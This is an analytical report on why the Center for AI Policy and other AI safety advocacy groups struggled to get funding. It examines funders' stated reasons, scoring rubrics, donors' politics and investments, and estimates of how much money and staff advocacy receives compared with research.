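Open Philanthropy and Longview both cited scarce funding. Williams's best guess was that direct 501(c)(4) advocacy received about 2.5 percent of all AI safety spending, or roughly $20 million of $800 million a year, but Williams was 90 percent confident only that the share lay between 1 and 15 percent. CAIP's minimum budget of $1.6 million would have taken 8 percent of that $20 million, a lot for one small group. But it would have been at most 1.6 percent of what Open Philanthropy alone directed to AI governance each year, which Green-Lowe put at $100 million or more.

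Tax law explains only part of the difference between them, and donors account for the rest. Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, paid for a large grant to Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), so the legal barriers do not stop it. The "sensitivities" mentioned in the letter may limit it instead. In 2024 Open Philanthropy announced a higher bar for any grant that might draw on Good Ventures' limited bandwidth. Replying to readers of that announcement, Moskovitz wrote that he spent some energy on nearly every cause he funded. As an example of a non-financial burden, he cited anxiety about possible retribution for the couple's national political work. Hostile press coverage may have added to this. A donor is entitled to weigh such burdens, but they are not evidence of the quality of CAIP's work, and a small group can do little to reduce them.

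The worry that a weak group crowds out better ones depends on how little time congressional staff have. Green-Lowe estimated that the average staffer has 20 to 30 minutes a year to think about AI. If that figure is right and fixed, it supports the funders' case more than his, because one poor meeting could use up all the time an office has for AI that year. Williams replied that interested offices take more meetings, and gave one example. Representative Bill Foster attended CAIP's demonstration of AI risks and later went to other AI safety events, and Williams thought he had left the demonstration slightly more interested. The example is weak, since a congressman who accepts such an invitation is probably interested already. The argument is more convincing for offices that had never discussed the subject, because CAIP could take little attention away from other groups there.

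Closing a group also hurts other groups. Green-Lowe warned in his May appeal that a shutdown would damage CAIP's relationships in Congress and make it harder for later advocates to succeed. A funder who worries about wasting staffers' time should also consider this harm, at least once the group already exists.

The most serious worry is that advocacy can entrench a bad law or make the issue partisan, whereas a useless research paper mostly wastes money. Congress rarely undoes its mistakes. Williams found that it has fully repealed fewer than one law per two-year term on average. Green-Lowe valued Congress partly because its laws last, since a good law passed now would still be in force when AI becomes most dangerous.

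A simple calculation helps to show how much higher the bar ought to be. Suppose a research grant and a lobbying grant of the same size each have a 10 percent chance of doing 100 units of good, and the lobbying grant also has a 3 percent chance of doing 100 units of harm. (These numbers are only for illustration.) Their expected values are:

Research: 10% × 100 = 10

Lobbying: (10% × 100) − (3% × 100) = 7

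To match the research grant, the lobbying grant would need a 13 percent chance of success, which is a higher bar, but not enormously so. A funder who sets it much higher must think that harm is much more likely than assumed here, or that the damage from a bad law would far outweigh the benefit of a good one. Both are possible, and no funder told CAIP which it believed.

Williams offered two ways to reduce the risk. A well-drafted bill can largely avoid entrenchment by including an expiry date or requiring Congress to renew it, and CAIP sought out offices in both parties to avoid partisanship. Williams added that AI was becoming a political issue anyway, so advocacy should be compared with a political debate that has no safety advocates in it. This is a good answer to funders who would rather stay out of politics altogether, but not to those who simply wanted more experienced people. One LessWrong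 commenter alleged, without giving particular cases, that Open Philanthropy had tried to restrain or even block people from explaining AI risk to policymakers. The commenter supposed the reason was their inexperience, and believed the blocking had become less severe over time. If funders did feel that way, CAIP would have made a poor first impression because it began with four volunteers new to politics, however experienced its later hires were.

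Finally, Open Philanthropy, Longview and an SFF recommender all told CAIP that better opportunities were available. This reason is the hardest to dispute or check, because none of them said which groups they meant. Open Philanthropy did not refuse to fund all 501(c)(4) advocacy, since Williams found one grant for it, to ARI, on the funder's public list. A former congressman leads ARI, which has the largest team working on the issue, so it could meet a test of political aptitude that CAIP failed. But ARI did not fill the same role as CAIP, and Williams knew of no group that kept drafting equally ambitious legislation after CAIP closed. ARI was not a better version of CAIP if the funders wanted someone to push for a licensing law. If they did not want that, a stronger lobbying record might not have helped CAIP much.

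### The dispute over scoring

Green-Lowe blamed the refusals partly on how funders choose what to support. He thought their staff, most of whom came from research, relied on instincts that favoured research. He wanted funders to publish rubrics that award a set number of points for each thing they value.

He had used such rubrics himself during five years at HomeBase, an organisation that ran yearly grant competitions for homelessness services in about 30 US counties. A rehousing programme could earn up to eight points for providing as many apartments as it had pledged, three for enrolling clients in health insurance and two for helping them raise their incomes. Independent judges scored whatever HomeBase could not count, and HomeBase averaged their ratings and published the results. Federal law required this procedure. He suggested scoring advocacy groups by counting meetings with politicians,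 well-attended events, favourable mentions in the press, endorsements that congressional offices quote, and edits to bills, weighted by importance. A funder could still overrule the total if it wrote down why.

One grantmaker told Green-Lowe that applicants graded on a rubric would work to raise their scores. This is Goodhart's law: a measure tends to stop being useful once people are rewarded for raising it. If meetings earn points, a group can book hundreds of them with staffers who have no influence over AI policy. Green-Lowe replied that a funder can also give points for the quality of meetings, and that cheating on a five-page rubric for a million-dollar grant is usually more trouble than it is worth. He compared this to restaurant inspections, where clean kitchens are still safer even though the checklist is published.

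The comparison is weak. Inspectors know that clean kitchens prevent illness, but nobody knows how many meetings it takes to lower the risk of an AI catastrophe, and assessing the quality of a meeting requires the personal judgement that Green-Lowe wanted to restrain. He also argued that funders in this field get almost no feedback on which grants worked, though he later said that measurement was possible but took more deliberate effort than in public health. That is a fair criticism of funders' instincts, but it would be just as hard to check whether a rubric gave points for the right things. Green-Lowe himself disliked one of the rubrics he used as an example. Ability Central, a foundation that supports people with disabilities, gave five times as many points for having disabled people in leadership as for showing that a project was needed. Green-Lowe answered that he could criticise those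 weights only because the foundation had written them down.

His argument about what applicants need to know is stronger. He asked how many bills Open Philanthropy expected CAIP to edit for $2 million, how many meetings it should have held, and how officials should have been talking about it. He had no answers when he began hiring in 2023 or when he closed the group. He wrote that if he had known the standard, he might have refused the job or changed the group's work. A funder could address this complaint with a page of examples, without assigning points.

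LTFF comes closest to doing so. It has published sample portfolios of grants that it would make at different budget levels. Most of the twenty or so examples involve research or study, and none is for direct lobbying, so a careful reader could have guessed CAIP's chances. It also scores applications. A principal investigator rates each one from −5 to +5, other fund managers may add ratings, and LTFF makes the grant if the average exceeds a threshold. The threshold used to be between 2.0 and 2.5 but had risen to 2.9 by the time LTFF described the system. An application with ratings of 4, 3 and 1.5 shows the effect:

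(4 + 3 + 1.5) ÷ 3 ≈ 2.83

The application would have received a grant under the old threshold but not under the new one, although nobody's opinion of it had changed. The system also gives a lone sceptic a lot of power. If the last rating were −1, the average would drop to 2.0 and the application would fail under either threshold, so one manager who thinks lobbying rarely works could block a grant to a lobbying group that two colleagues like. Green-Lowe complained that the number only records each manager's overall impression. When he asked whether LTFF had formal criteria, a fund manager replied that no functional fund in the world did, and that LTFF deliberately employed people with different principles. The claim about other funds is wrong, as HomeBase and Ability Central show, but having managers with different principles is a sensible reason not to impose a single rubric.

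Another LTFF manager had once proposed a common unit, the "micro-doom", equal to a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe. A project that lowers the risk by 0.01 percentage points would avert 100 of them. If a year of CAIP's work, at $1.6 million, did that, each micro-doom averted would cost $16,000. If it averted only one, the cost would be $1.6 million. The manager later decided that such estimates were very difficult and that grantmakers mostly had to rely on qualitative best guesses. Green-Lowe answered that even a rough order of magnitude would help, and that if funders could not manage one, they should give high priority to every plausible grant in the best category, which he took to be advocacy. That conclusion does not follow, because a funder who cannot tell whether CAIP averted one micro-doom or a hundred has no better way of knowing whether advocacy beats research.

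Staffing probably explains the short letters better than any principle does. A grantmaker who left Coefficient Giving in early 2026 made a low-confidence estimate that 30 to 60 full-time equivalents worldwide investigate and recommend AI safety grants. This person had regularly seen proposals that might have cleared the bar wait too long or fail for lack of anyone to examine them. Green-Lowe thought money could fix this. He took a typical overhead rate for foundations, about 12 percent of grants, and proposed spending 5 percent of that on rubrics:

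$100,000,000 × 12% × 5% = $600,000 a year

Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, the organisation behind LessWrong, replied that the shortage was of grantmakers. He said that few people competent to do the work want to do it full time, and that assessing a part-time grantmaker takes as long as assessing a full-time one.

In 2016, Open Philanthropy acknowledged that its informal approach could leave decisions to an intellectually insulated group who reinforced one another's views, and that it was sometimes hard to separate the case for a grant from the relationships around it. It now considers its network larger and more varied. A written explanation for each refusal would make it easier for a colleague to notice when friendships affected a decision, though a rubric would not remove them from the process.

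### Whether donors' politics decided grants

Habryka made a more serious accusation, based on what he had heard, that Open Philanthropy would not fund policy work that was "even slightly right of center" because Moskovitz was active in the Democratic Party and did not want the association. He said policy groups would then avoid Republicans for fear of losing all their funding, which would make AI a more partisan issue. He labelled his comment as partly speculation but was confident of the broad trends. He also had a grievance, since Lightcone had lost its funding from Open Philanthropy. A reply to the forum question *Has your organisation lost funding due to the Good Ventures funding shift?* reposted his comment on 6 November 2024, so the accusation was circulating several months before Open Philanthropy turned CAIP down.

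Muehlhauser answered that almost all the US work his team funded was nonpartisan or bipartisan. He wrote that work with conservative audiences was especially urgent because most people in AI policy were personally left of centre, and that his team regularly recommended right-of-centre projects to several funders. After a reader noticed that he had not said whether Good Ventures was one of them, Muehlhauser confirmed that Good Ventures did not consider itself the right funder for some kinds of right-of-centre AI policy advocacy. He called the boundaries fuzzy and far narrower than Habryka had claimed. He said other donors had millions of dollars available, perhaps tens of millions, and he thought there were too few good projects to fund.

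They also disagreed about how much those other donors mattered. Habryka estimated that Good Ventures provided at least 95 percent of the giving that Open Philanthropy influenced. Muehlhauser denied this, particularly for his own team, and Habryka accepted that the share could be substantially lower in AI governance, where he had much less information. Muehlhauser acknowledged that the other donors declined most of Open Philanthropy's recommendations, but said that, taken together, the recommendations often led to funding for the recommended groups.

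Habryka was therefore right that a restriction existed, but he was wrong about its extent, or at least exaggerated it. The restriction also loosened, with Open Philanthropy reporting in October 2025 that Good Ventures would consider a wider range of right-of-centre AI policy grants, case by case. The Survival and Flourishing Fund lists Moskovitz as a second funder beside Tallinn in its 2026 round. It recommended $785,000 of his money for the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-of-centre think tank, and about $3 million for Habryka's Lightcone.

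There is little sign that CAIP lost its grant because of party politics. It worked with both parties and endorsed a Republican congressman, Tom Kean Jr. of New Jersey, and none of the letters mentions either fact. The restriction probably did more harm to groups that worked mainly with conservatives, and it came at a bad time for the whole field because Republicans were about to take control in Washington.

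### Whether investments in AI companies decided grants

Critics also suspected a financial motive. CAIP's licensing proposal was meant to restrain companies like Anthropic, and Moskovitz and Tallinn both invested in Anthropic's first major funding round. Holden Karnofsky, who used to lead Open Philanthropy, is married to Anthropic's president. He has disclosed that she pledged 80 percent of her shares to charity, though the pledge is not legally binding.

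The reader who raised this under Williams's post-mortem suggested, without accusing anyone of greed, that people with a stake in a company come to want it to succeed and hire staff who sincerely share their outlook, much as newspaper owners do. Williams doubted that profit played a role but thought that some major funders trusted AI companies to behave responsibly and so thought it too early to lobby for strict rules. Muehlhauser's public statements do not fit that description. He wrote that the companies were creating enormous risks, that their precautions were inadequate and that they needed substantial regulation. He also said that groups his team supported regularly advocated policies that nearly all the leading developers seemed to oppose.

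The concern has grown along with Anthropic's value. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* reports that Coefficient Giving, an obvious destination for newly wealthy employees' donations, now seeks donors of more than $250,000 a year. *ea as a moloch nobody chose*, a 2026 forum essay, argues that these donors will tend to favour similar causes because they share information, friends, advisers and an interest in the company's success. It concedes that some of them may support groups close to PauseAI, and treats the outcome as something to test.

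Tallinn has already tried to steer AI towards safety by investing in it. In Semafor's *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI’s hottest startups*, he said he had put more than $100 million into over 100 startups to "displace money that doesn't care". By then he thought the plan had failed, because people who worried in private avoided acting publicly. He has since described his policy as investing in AI and spending the proceeds on AI safety. He admits he is unsure whether his investments have done more good than harm, and that shares he cannot easily sell limit how much he can give.

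Tallinn has a direct conflict of interest, since strict licensing might reduce the value of the shares that pay for his grants. Yet the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which mainly distributes his money, supplied more than half of what CAIP raised in the year to May 2025. In its 2026 round, SFF recommended a further $1,017,000 from Tallinn and $480,000 from Moskovitz for PauseAI Global, which campaigns to halt the development of the most advanced AI.

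Investors in Anthropic can therefore support people who want to restrain it. Tallinn's case is weaker evidence about his own judgement than it seems, because he left much of the choice to recommenders who may own no Anthropic shares. An investor who worries about bias could do the same. A stake in Anthropic cannot by itself explain why Open Philanthropy refused to fund CAIP, since Tallinn also had a stake and his money kept the group going.

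## Grant records: how few funders there were and which groups ran short

Each refusal hurt the Center for AI Policy (CAIP) badly because very few institutions paid for direct advocacy. In 2025 Williams reviewed the public grants of seven AI safety funders and found that only three had funded a 501(c)(4) group. Open Philanthropy had recommended one such grant, to Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI). The Future of Life Institute (FLI) has its own 501(c)(4) and did not normally fund others, but had recently made an exception for Encode. Only the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) had supported several, including CAIP, Encode and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund.

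The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) and the AI Risk Mitigation Fund, which grew out of it, seemed to have funded no 501(c)(4) groups. Founders Pledge, a charity that advises entrepreneurs on their giving, left these groups out of its AI recommendations. Longview listed no grants to them, but it keeps most of its grants private, so it may have made some.

Tallinn's money also supported some of the other funders. In 2024 the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $530,000 for the AI Risk Mitigation Fund, $522,000 for Longview and $90,000 for Manifund. A lobbying group that approached all of them was therefore seeking money from organisations that shared a donor.

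### Advocacy's share of the money

Williams estimates that direct advocacy gets about 2.5 percent of AI safety money. He started from published grants, where the share was less than 2 percent. The true share is almost certainly higher, because some funders deliberately leave political grants off their lists and individual donors rarely publish anything. Williams's 90 percent range is wide, from 1 to 15 percent, to allow for these missing grants. The 2.5 percent figure came from someone familiar with the field's funding, whose own range was 1 to 10 percent.

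The field's total spending is also a guess. Williams put it between $400 million and $2 billion a year, and the $20 million figure for advocacy assumes a total of $800 million. Other values within the two ranges give very different estimates of advocacy spending.

| Advocacy's share | If the total is $400 million | If the total is $800 million | If the total is $2 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $4 million | $8 million | $20 million |
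| 2.5% | $10 million | $20 million | $50 million |
| 15% | $60 million | $120 million | $300 million |

The highest figure in the table is 75 times the lowest. Either extreme would require both guesses to be badly wrong in the same direction, so the true figure is probably well between the two.

Staff numbers offer a rough check. In spring 2025 Green-Lowe counted the equivalent of 55.75 full-time advocates in US AI governance, without CAIP's ten staff. At CAIP's cost of about $160,000 a person, employing all of them for a year would have cost:

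(55.75 + 10) × $160,000 ≈ $10.5 million

Green-Lowe's count includes communications staff and covers only the United States, so it is not exactly comparable to Williams's estimate. Other groups may also pay more than CAIP did. Even so, the high figures are hard to believe. Spending of $20 million would come to about $304,000 per advocate, which is possible if it includes polling, events and advertising, but $120 million would come to $1.8 million each. Advocacy probably received about $10 million to $20 million a year, and CAIP's minimum budget of $1.6 million would have been 8 to 16 percent of that.

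Advocacy's small share of the $800 million does not prove that funders made a mistake. The total includes technical research, which can need expensive computing, while lobbying mostly needs salaries. Comparing advocacy with policy research is fairer, and Green-Lowe tried to do that by counting people.

### Three researchers for each advocate

Green-Lowe counted 202.5 full-time equivalent researchers in US AI governance:

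202.5 ÷ 55.75 ≈ 3.6 researchers for each advocate

He used organisations' websites and people's LinkedIn profiles, and sorted staff mostly by job title. "Fellow" and "policy analyst" counted as research, while "communications director" and "government relations associate" counted as advocacy. He divided managers and support staff by what their organisation did. He left out government employees, most professors, people working on technical safety, and groups that mainly recruit or raise money. He did not publish the list of names, because many people in the field prefer to keep a low profile, but he offered to share it privately with anyone with a good reason to see it.

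Several of these choices affect the result. Green-Lowe excluded his own staff because he expected them to leave the field, which removed about 15 percent of the country's full-time advocates from the count. He also left out Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, and research groups based in Britain. The last row below is a hypothetical case in which 20 of the people he called researchers spend their time briefing Congress.

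| Change to the count | Researchers | Advocates | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 202.5 | 55.75 | 3.6 to 1 |
| Include CAIP's ten staff as advocates | 202.5 | 65.75 | 3.1 to 1 |
| Include Epoch AI's 22 staff as researchers | 224.5 | 55.75 | 4.0 to 1 |
| Include 64 researchers at three British groups | 266.5 | 55.75 | 4.8 to 1 |
| Move 20 analysts from research to advocacy | 182.5 | 75.75 | 2.4 to 1 |

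Green-Lowe made a similar adjustment himself. He assumed that every researcher spent a tenth of their time on advocacy and did it half as well as a professional, and got roughly 180 researchers to 65 advocates. The exact ratio is uncertain, but researchers outnumber advocates by at least two to one under all of these assumptions.

The right ratio of researchers to advocates is harder to determine. Green-Lowe argued that most people should do the work closest to the goal. He compared policy research to surveying a building site, because he thought it mostly helps by making advocates more effective. One surveyor is well worth having on a site with 1,000 workers, since a better layout helps all the builders, but a full-time surveyor on a site with two workers would use up half the labour. *An Activist View of AI Governance*, the overview of his essays, adds that most governance research is too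 abstract to help advocates much.

The comparison overlooks that advocates, regulators and foreign governments can all use the same paper for years, while a surveyor's plan is useful on only one site. Advocates may also need a lot of research before they know which laws to ask for. Green-Lowe replied that researchers had already done enough of this, and listed eleven proposals that nobody had worked out in detail or taken to lawmakers. That list is better evidence of a shortage of advocates than the ratio is, because it identifies work that was ready for somebody to take further.

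*The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, a 2026 essay by the head of CeSIA, a French AI safety think tank, also gives about 3.6 researchers per advocate in the United States and says that about a fifth of the roughly 500 people in AI safety governance worldwide do advocacy. A ratio of 3.6 to 1 makes advocates 22 percent of the total, so the worldwide share is probably Green-Lowe's American ratio applied to the whole world rather than a new count.

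The essay does make a separate argument that bears on funders' claims that they had better options than CAIP. It says that policymakers rarely change their minds after hearing something once, and that they are persuaded by hearing it from several independent people. If so, a funder should not reject a second or third advocacy group just because it repeats what the first one says. The essay's author discloses running an organisation that does this kind of work.

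### Who evaluates the grants

To test his theory that funders' research backgrounds shaped their choices, Green-Lowe reviewed the public biographies of people who evaluated AI safety grants at Open Philanthropy, Longview, LTFF, SFF and Macroscopic Ventures. He found one person with clear expertise in political advocacy, five borderline cases and ten people with minor experience, such as a few internships. Another 15 had backgrounds mainly in research.

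He gave each borderline case half the weight of an expert. He gave each person with minor experience 15 percent, because a year in politics is about a seventh of the experience he would expect from someone in mid-career:

Political experience: 1 + (5 × 0.5) + (10 × 0.15) = 5

The borderline cases had usually done research too, so he also added half of each to the research side. He did the same for three of the ten people with minor political experience:

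Research experience: 15 + (5 × 0.5) + (3 × 0.5) = 19

That gives 3.8 researchers for each political expert. The figure of five is a weighted total, so it does not mean these funders employed five political experts. At least one borderline case was a post that Longview had not yet filled.

The ratio depends heavily on the weights. Counting only the clear cases gives 15 to 1. Treating all five borderline cases as political experts, and giving the ten people with minor experience half weight, gives 16.5 to 11, or 1.5 to 1. Green-Lowe also counted recent graduates as researchers and did not count policy research at a Washington think tank as political experience. Both choices made the political side look smaller. He left out SFF's anonymous evaluators. The count supports his claim that people with long careers in politics were scarce at these funders, but not a precise figure of nearly four to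 one.

It cannot show that the staff's backgrounds caused the refusals. A funder that decides research is more valuable will naturally hire people who understand research, so the preference may have come before the staff. The preference and the hiring may also both reflect the history of the field, which had researchers long before it had lobbyists. Green-Lowe thought he had ruled out the good reasons for preferring research, leaving bias as the best explanation, but readers who accept some of those reasons have less need to explain the preference by bias.

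SFF's record does not fit his theory well. Its largest listed recommendation in 2024, $1,621,000, went to the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, a lobbying group. The recommenders who agreed to be named included Scott Alexander, a blogger, and Benjamin Todd, who co-founded a career advice charity, neither of whom is known as a lobbyist. Some of the anonymous recommenders may have had more political experience, but people from outside politics at least took part in a process that funded lobbying generously.

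Personal networks may matter more than résumés. An LTFF manager said that managers normally step aside if an applicant is their romantic partner, and probably if the applicant is a close friend. For more distant relationships, they usually just disclose the connection. This seems reasonable in a small field, but it means that researchers often assess other researchers they know, while a lobbyist is more likely to be a stranger to them.

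A funder could test for bias by giving the same proposals to evaluators with and without political careers and comparing their scores. Staff changes also offer a rough test. Open Philanthropy hired a governance expert in April 2025, shortly after turning down CAIP, and Longview advertised for an AI policy expert that June. If Green-Lowe is right, both should have become more willing to fund advocacy, assuming their donors and the political climate stayed much the same.

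### How the other groups fared

Like CAIP, three of the other six groups (the Action Fund, Encode and PauseAI US) had received money from SFF. ARI, FLI and the AI Policy Network (AIPN) relied mainly on other sources. Even the groups that shared a funder with CAIP ended up in very different positions.

| Group | Main known funders | Known sums | Position in 2025 | Latest known position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
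| ARI | Open Philanthropy, Omidyar Network, Inclusive Abundance Action, its founders | One "significant" grant through Open Philanthropy | Largest team in the field; no reported shortage | Still lists Coefficient Giving as a supporter |
| Center for AI Safety Action Fund | SFF | $600,000 (2023), $1,621,000 (2024), $772,000 (2025) | Seeking money after a smaller SFF award | No reported closure |
| Encode | SFF, FLI | $50,000 (2024) and $516,000 (2025) from SFF; a larger FLI grant | Better funded but still raising money | No reported closure |
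| AIPN | Individual donors | None published by donor | Seeking money | Sister charity planned to spend $3.87 million in 2026 |
| PauseAI US | Individual donors, SFF, FLI | About $100,000 from a public appeal; $200,000 from FLI (2026) | Began the year with money for about four months | Active in Washington in spring 2026 |
| FLI | Vitalik Buterin | An endowment from a very large gift | Secure | Still making grants in May 2026 |

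FLI was in the safest position. Williams thought Buterin's gift had left it with so little need to raise money that it was unclear what another donation would pay for. Its money did not necessarily help the other lobbying groups. In a joint round that the Survival and Flourishing Fund published in late 2023, FLI gave $1,548,000 to four research and policy organisations, none of which were among the congressional lobbying groups described here. Its later grants to Encode and PauseAI US were a change from this.

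ARI seems to have been the best placed of the groups without an endowment, although no published figure shows the size of its reserves. It does not appear in SFF's 2024 or 2025 lists, so it had little to lose when SFF became less generous to lobbying groups. It may have depended just as heavily on Open Philanthropy, though.

### A larger SFF round with less for lobbying

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* recommended $34.33 million, up from $19.01 million the year before. About 86 percent went to AI, according to *SFF 2025 funding by cause area*, an analysis posted on the Effective Altruism Forum. Funding for lobbying groups did not grow.

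In 2024 SFF recommended a total of $1,959,000 for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, CAIP and Encode, about 10 percent of the round. In 2025 it recommended $1,671,000, about 5 percent of the round, for the Action Fund, Encode and the Secure AI Project, which lobbies state legislatures. The round grew by 81 percent while the total for these groups fell by 15 percent. SFF says its lists contain most of its recommendations, so a missing grant could change the comparison somewhat.

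This fits Green-Lowe's warning in May 2025 that SFF had placed new limits on grants to 501(c)(4) groups. SFF's rules for its 2026 round require a nonprofit to have charity status or a charity sponsor, which, read literally, excludes an independent 501(c)(4). Such groups may still be able to get funding by another route, since most of the Action Fund's money in 2023 came through Survival and Flourishing Corp, a company that works alongside SFF.

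The Action Fund's recommendation fell by $849,000 between the two years, almost three times what SFF had recommended for CAIP in 2024. The Action Fund did not close, however. It may have had other donors or larger reserves, and its sister charity could pay for work that was not lobbying. But it did not have money to spare. *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round*, an SFF list meant to attract other donors, includes both the Action Fund and Encode. The larger of the two figures beside each name is $840,000 for the Action Fund and $170,000 for Encode.

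Encode's recommendation grew tenfold, but it depended on very few people. SFF divides its evaluators into a Main Track of six people and two specialised tracks of three each. The Freedom Track, which looks for ways to prevent AI from concentrating power, accounted for $504,000 of Encode's $516,000, and the Main Track accounted for the other $12,000. If different people had sat on the Freedom Track, Encode might have received very little.

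The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) is a helpful but unreliable funder. It changes its evaluators for each round, although some return, and tells applicants that past support does not guarantee more. A round takes six to eight months, but applicants can get an advance, called a speculation grant, within about a month. The advance helps with immediate bills but leaves them unsure whether they can afford their staff next year.

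SFF has tried to make its grantees less dependent on it. In 2025 it offered about $9.7 million as matching pledges, which it pays only as other people donate. The Action Fund and Encode received none of their awards as matching pledges, which made their money more certain but gave other donors no extra reason to contribute.

### The same people with a charity and a lobbying group

Comparing AIPN with its sister charity, the AI Policy Institute, is a small test of Williams's theory that the funding system favours research. SFF recommended $142,000 for the institute in 2024 and $1,635,000 in 2025, the second-largest sum on that year's list. AIPN appears on neither year's list.

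The institute's 2025 award equaled 42 percent of its 2026 base budget, while AIPN relied on individual donors. Williams's theory predicts this pattern. But AIPN may not have applied to SFF, and the evaluators may have favored the institute because the polling impressed them, not simply because they were more comfortable with a charity.

SFF's recommendations for the two Center for AI Safety organisations followed the opposite pattern. It recommended more for the Action Fund than for its sister charity in both 2024 ($1,621,000 against $1,146,000) and 2025 ($772,000 against $289,000). The charity had already received a speculation grant of $433,911 in the 2025 round, which it could keep, but that was still less than the Action Fund's award. SFF's evaluators were evidently willing to favour a lobbying group when they thought it was the better use of money. The bias that Williams described, if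 it exists, varies a lot between funders and applicants.

### PauseAI US and the advantage of being small

PauseAI US came closest to sharing CAIP's fate. Tallinn's money had helped it begin. In 2023 Lightspeed Grants, another programme he largely funded, awarded $88,900 to Elmore's campaign for a moratorium on advanced AI. Elmore later received several speculation grants from SFF and expected more money from its main 2024 round, but got none. In November 2024 she announced that the group had full funding only until the end of the year. SFF's 2024 list leaves out the speculation grants because it covers only groups that won a recommendation, so a group missing from the list may still have received SFF money that year.

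PauseAI US had three full-time staff and planned to spend $260,000 a year on salaries, about $24,000 on running costs and up to $15,000 on events. That comes to $299,000 a year, or about $25,000 a month. It asked for $150,000 to last until the middle of 2025 and raised about $100,000:

$100,000 ÷ $24,900 per month ≈ 4 months

One supporter, Greg Colbourn, gave PauseAI US a bitcoin worth $90,000, about nine-tenths of the total donated. The rest would have kept the group going for less than two weeks. It relied on a large network of volunteers for campaigning, but depended on one rich supporter to cover its payroll when it most needed money.

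The same gift would have covered about three weeks of CAIP's minimum budget, compared with more than three and a half months at PauseAI US. With its smaller payroll, PauseAI US could survive on a gift that an individual might decide to make after reading an appeal, while CAIP needed an institution or many such individuals at once. But the smaller payroll also meant a much smaller professional staff, and only one of PauseAI US's three employees lobbied in Washington.

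Tax status was not the main obstacle to funding for PauseAI US. While the group waited for the IRS to approve its application, donors could make deductible gifts through Manifund, which charged a 5 percent fee. PauseAI US obtained 501(c)(3) status soon afterwards. Funders that still did not give must have had other reasons, such as its protests, its demand for an international pause, its record or their view of its leaders.

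PauseAI US raised less money from its popularity on the Effective Altruism Forum than it had hoped. Many of the forum's readers belong to the effective altruism (EA) movement, which tries to use evidence to decide how to do the most good. Elmore answered readers' questions at length during the forum's 2024 donation election, and the group ranked well but missed the prize money. In *Thoughts on my relationship to EA*, her later appeal for donations, she wrote that some readers had donated separately, but that she no longer thought trying to convince the community was worth her time.

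Elsewhere she was more optimistic, saying that PauseAI US was not especially "challenged" at raising money for a group of its age and had more varied funders than most charities supported by Open Philanthropy or LTFF. That may have been true by the time she wrote it, but it was not true of the 2024 appeal. She also claimed that Open Philanthropy had given her the runaround because it wanted Anthropic to win. She cited no evidence for that motive, and a funder that disliked protests or doubted her judgement might have done the same.

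The group was still campaigning in spring 2026. After an attack on OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, Fortune's *Pause AI and Stop AI* (Goldman, 2026) covered activist groups and showed Elmore at a recent demonstration on Capitol Hill. In May, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) announced a $200,000 grant to the group (*PauseAI US*, 2026). That would have paid for eight months at the group's 2025 budget, though probably less by then because the organisation had grown. FLI gave the money for public awareness and community building, so it supported grassroots organising more clearly than meetings with Congress.

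### The split between PauseAI and PauseAI US

PauseAI US is legally separate from PauseAI Global, and the two had long competed for some of the same donors. When a donor asked in 2024 which to support, Elmore recommended her own group, PauseAI US. She said it was better run, had full-time staff and worked in the country where most of the leading AI companies are based. PauseAI Global had no full-time employees then and relied on volunteers.

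By 2026 PauseAI Global was trying to set itself apart from PauseAI US. In a fundraising appeal for PauseAI Global, da Rui and Fournes told readers that the two groups had different leaders and different approaches. PauseAI Global also formally withdrew its endorsement of PauseAI US's leadership that year, citing its own rule against attacking people's character. Elmore had publicly condemned people who worked for AI companies, including some who worked on safety, and had called for trials of AI company employees. Her defenders argued that the danger justified such criticism, and some thought PauseAI Global's rule was too broad.

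The split could affect both groups' income. One commenter said PauseAI US might run out of money if it had few sources of support, because donors already had doubts about Elmore's conduct. That was speculation, and no published accounts show that donors left. Another commenter thought that fear of upsetting major funders had influenced PauseAI Global. This person said SFF had refused to fund PauseAI Global under a ban on advocacy and on anything resembling a call for violence, supposedly including jokes.

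Neither PauseAI group appears on SFF's 2024 or 2025 lists. But SFF recommended money for the Action Fund and Encode in both years, so any ban on advocacy either came later or was narrower than the commenter described. Even without a formal ban, a group that campaigns against AI companies may have to consider how its language will sound to wealthy donors as well as the public, particularly when a few donors can pay for its whole staff.

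### Only one confirmed closure

CAIP is the only Washington group warning of catastrophic AI risk that is confirmed to have closed in 2025. None of the other six is confirmed to have had mass layoffs. Williams listed AIPN, Encode, PauseAI US and the Action Fund as looking for money in September 2025, but nearly every nonprofit does that, including healthy ones. PauseAI US had a documented emergency, and the Action Fund had a large drop in support from one major funder. The evidence of distress at AIPN and Encode is much weaker.

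Apart Research and Arkose, which are research and training groups rather than advocacy groups, also struggled for funding in 2025. Arkose helps machine-learning researchers move into AI safety. Apart does technical research and doesn't lobby, but it still lost an important grant when SFF left it off the 2025 list. SFF had recommended $294,000 for Apart in 2024, almost exactly what it recommended for CAIP.

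## The record of work in Congress: which channels the money kept open

The Center for AI Policy (CAIP) spent most of its effort in Washington getting to know the aides who advise members of Congress on AI. By May 2025 it had held 406 meetings with congressional offices, Green-Lowe reported. He wrote that CAIP met most of the people responsible for AI policy in the House and Senate for half an hour about once a quarter. It had two lobbyists for 535 members, so he cannot have meant every office:

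406 meetings ÷ 8 quarters ≈ 51 meetings per quarter

Even if CAIP had held all 406 meetings in its last year, it would have averaged only about 100 a quarter. His description makes sense if he meant the few dozen offices and committees that take the lead on AI. A small group was probably right to concentrate on them, but most members' offices must have had little contact with CAIP.

Green-Lowe was startled by how many staffers had never heard that AI could cause a catastrophe. He held panels on subjects they already followed, such as music, education and national security, to meet people who would not otherwise have known about CAIP. Williams counted eight of these panels, which reached over 150 staffers. CAIP also ran happy hours where staffers could meet researchers.

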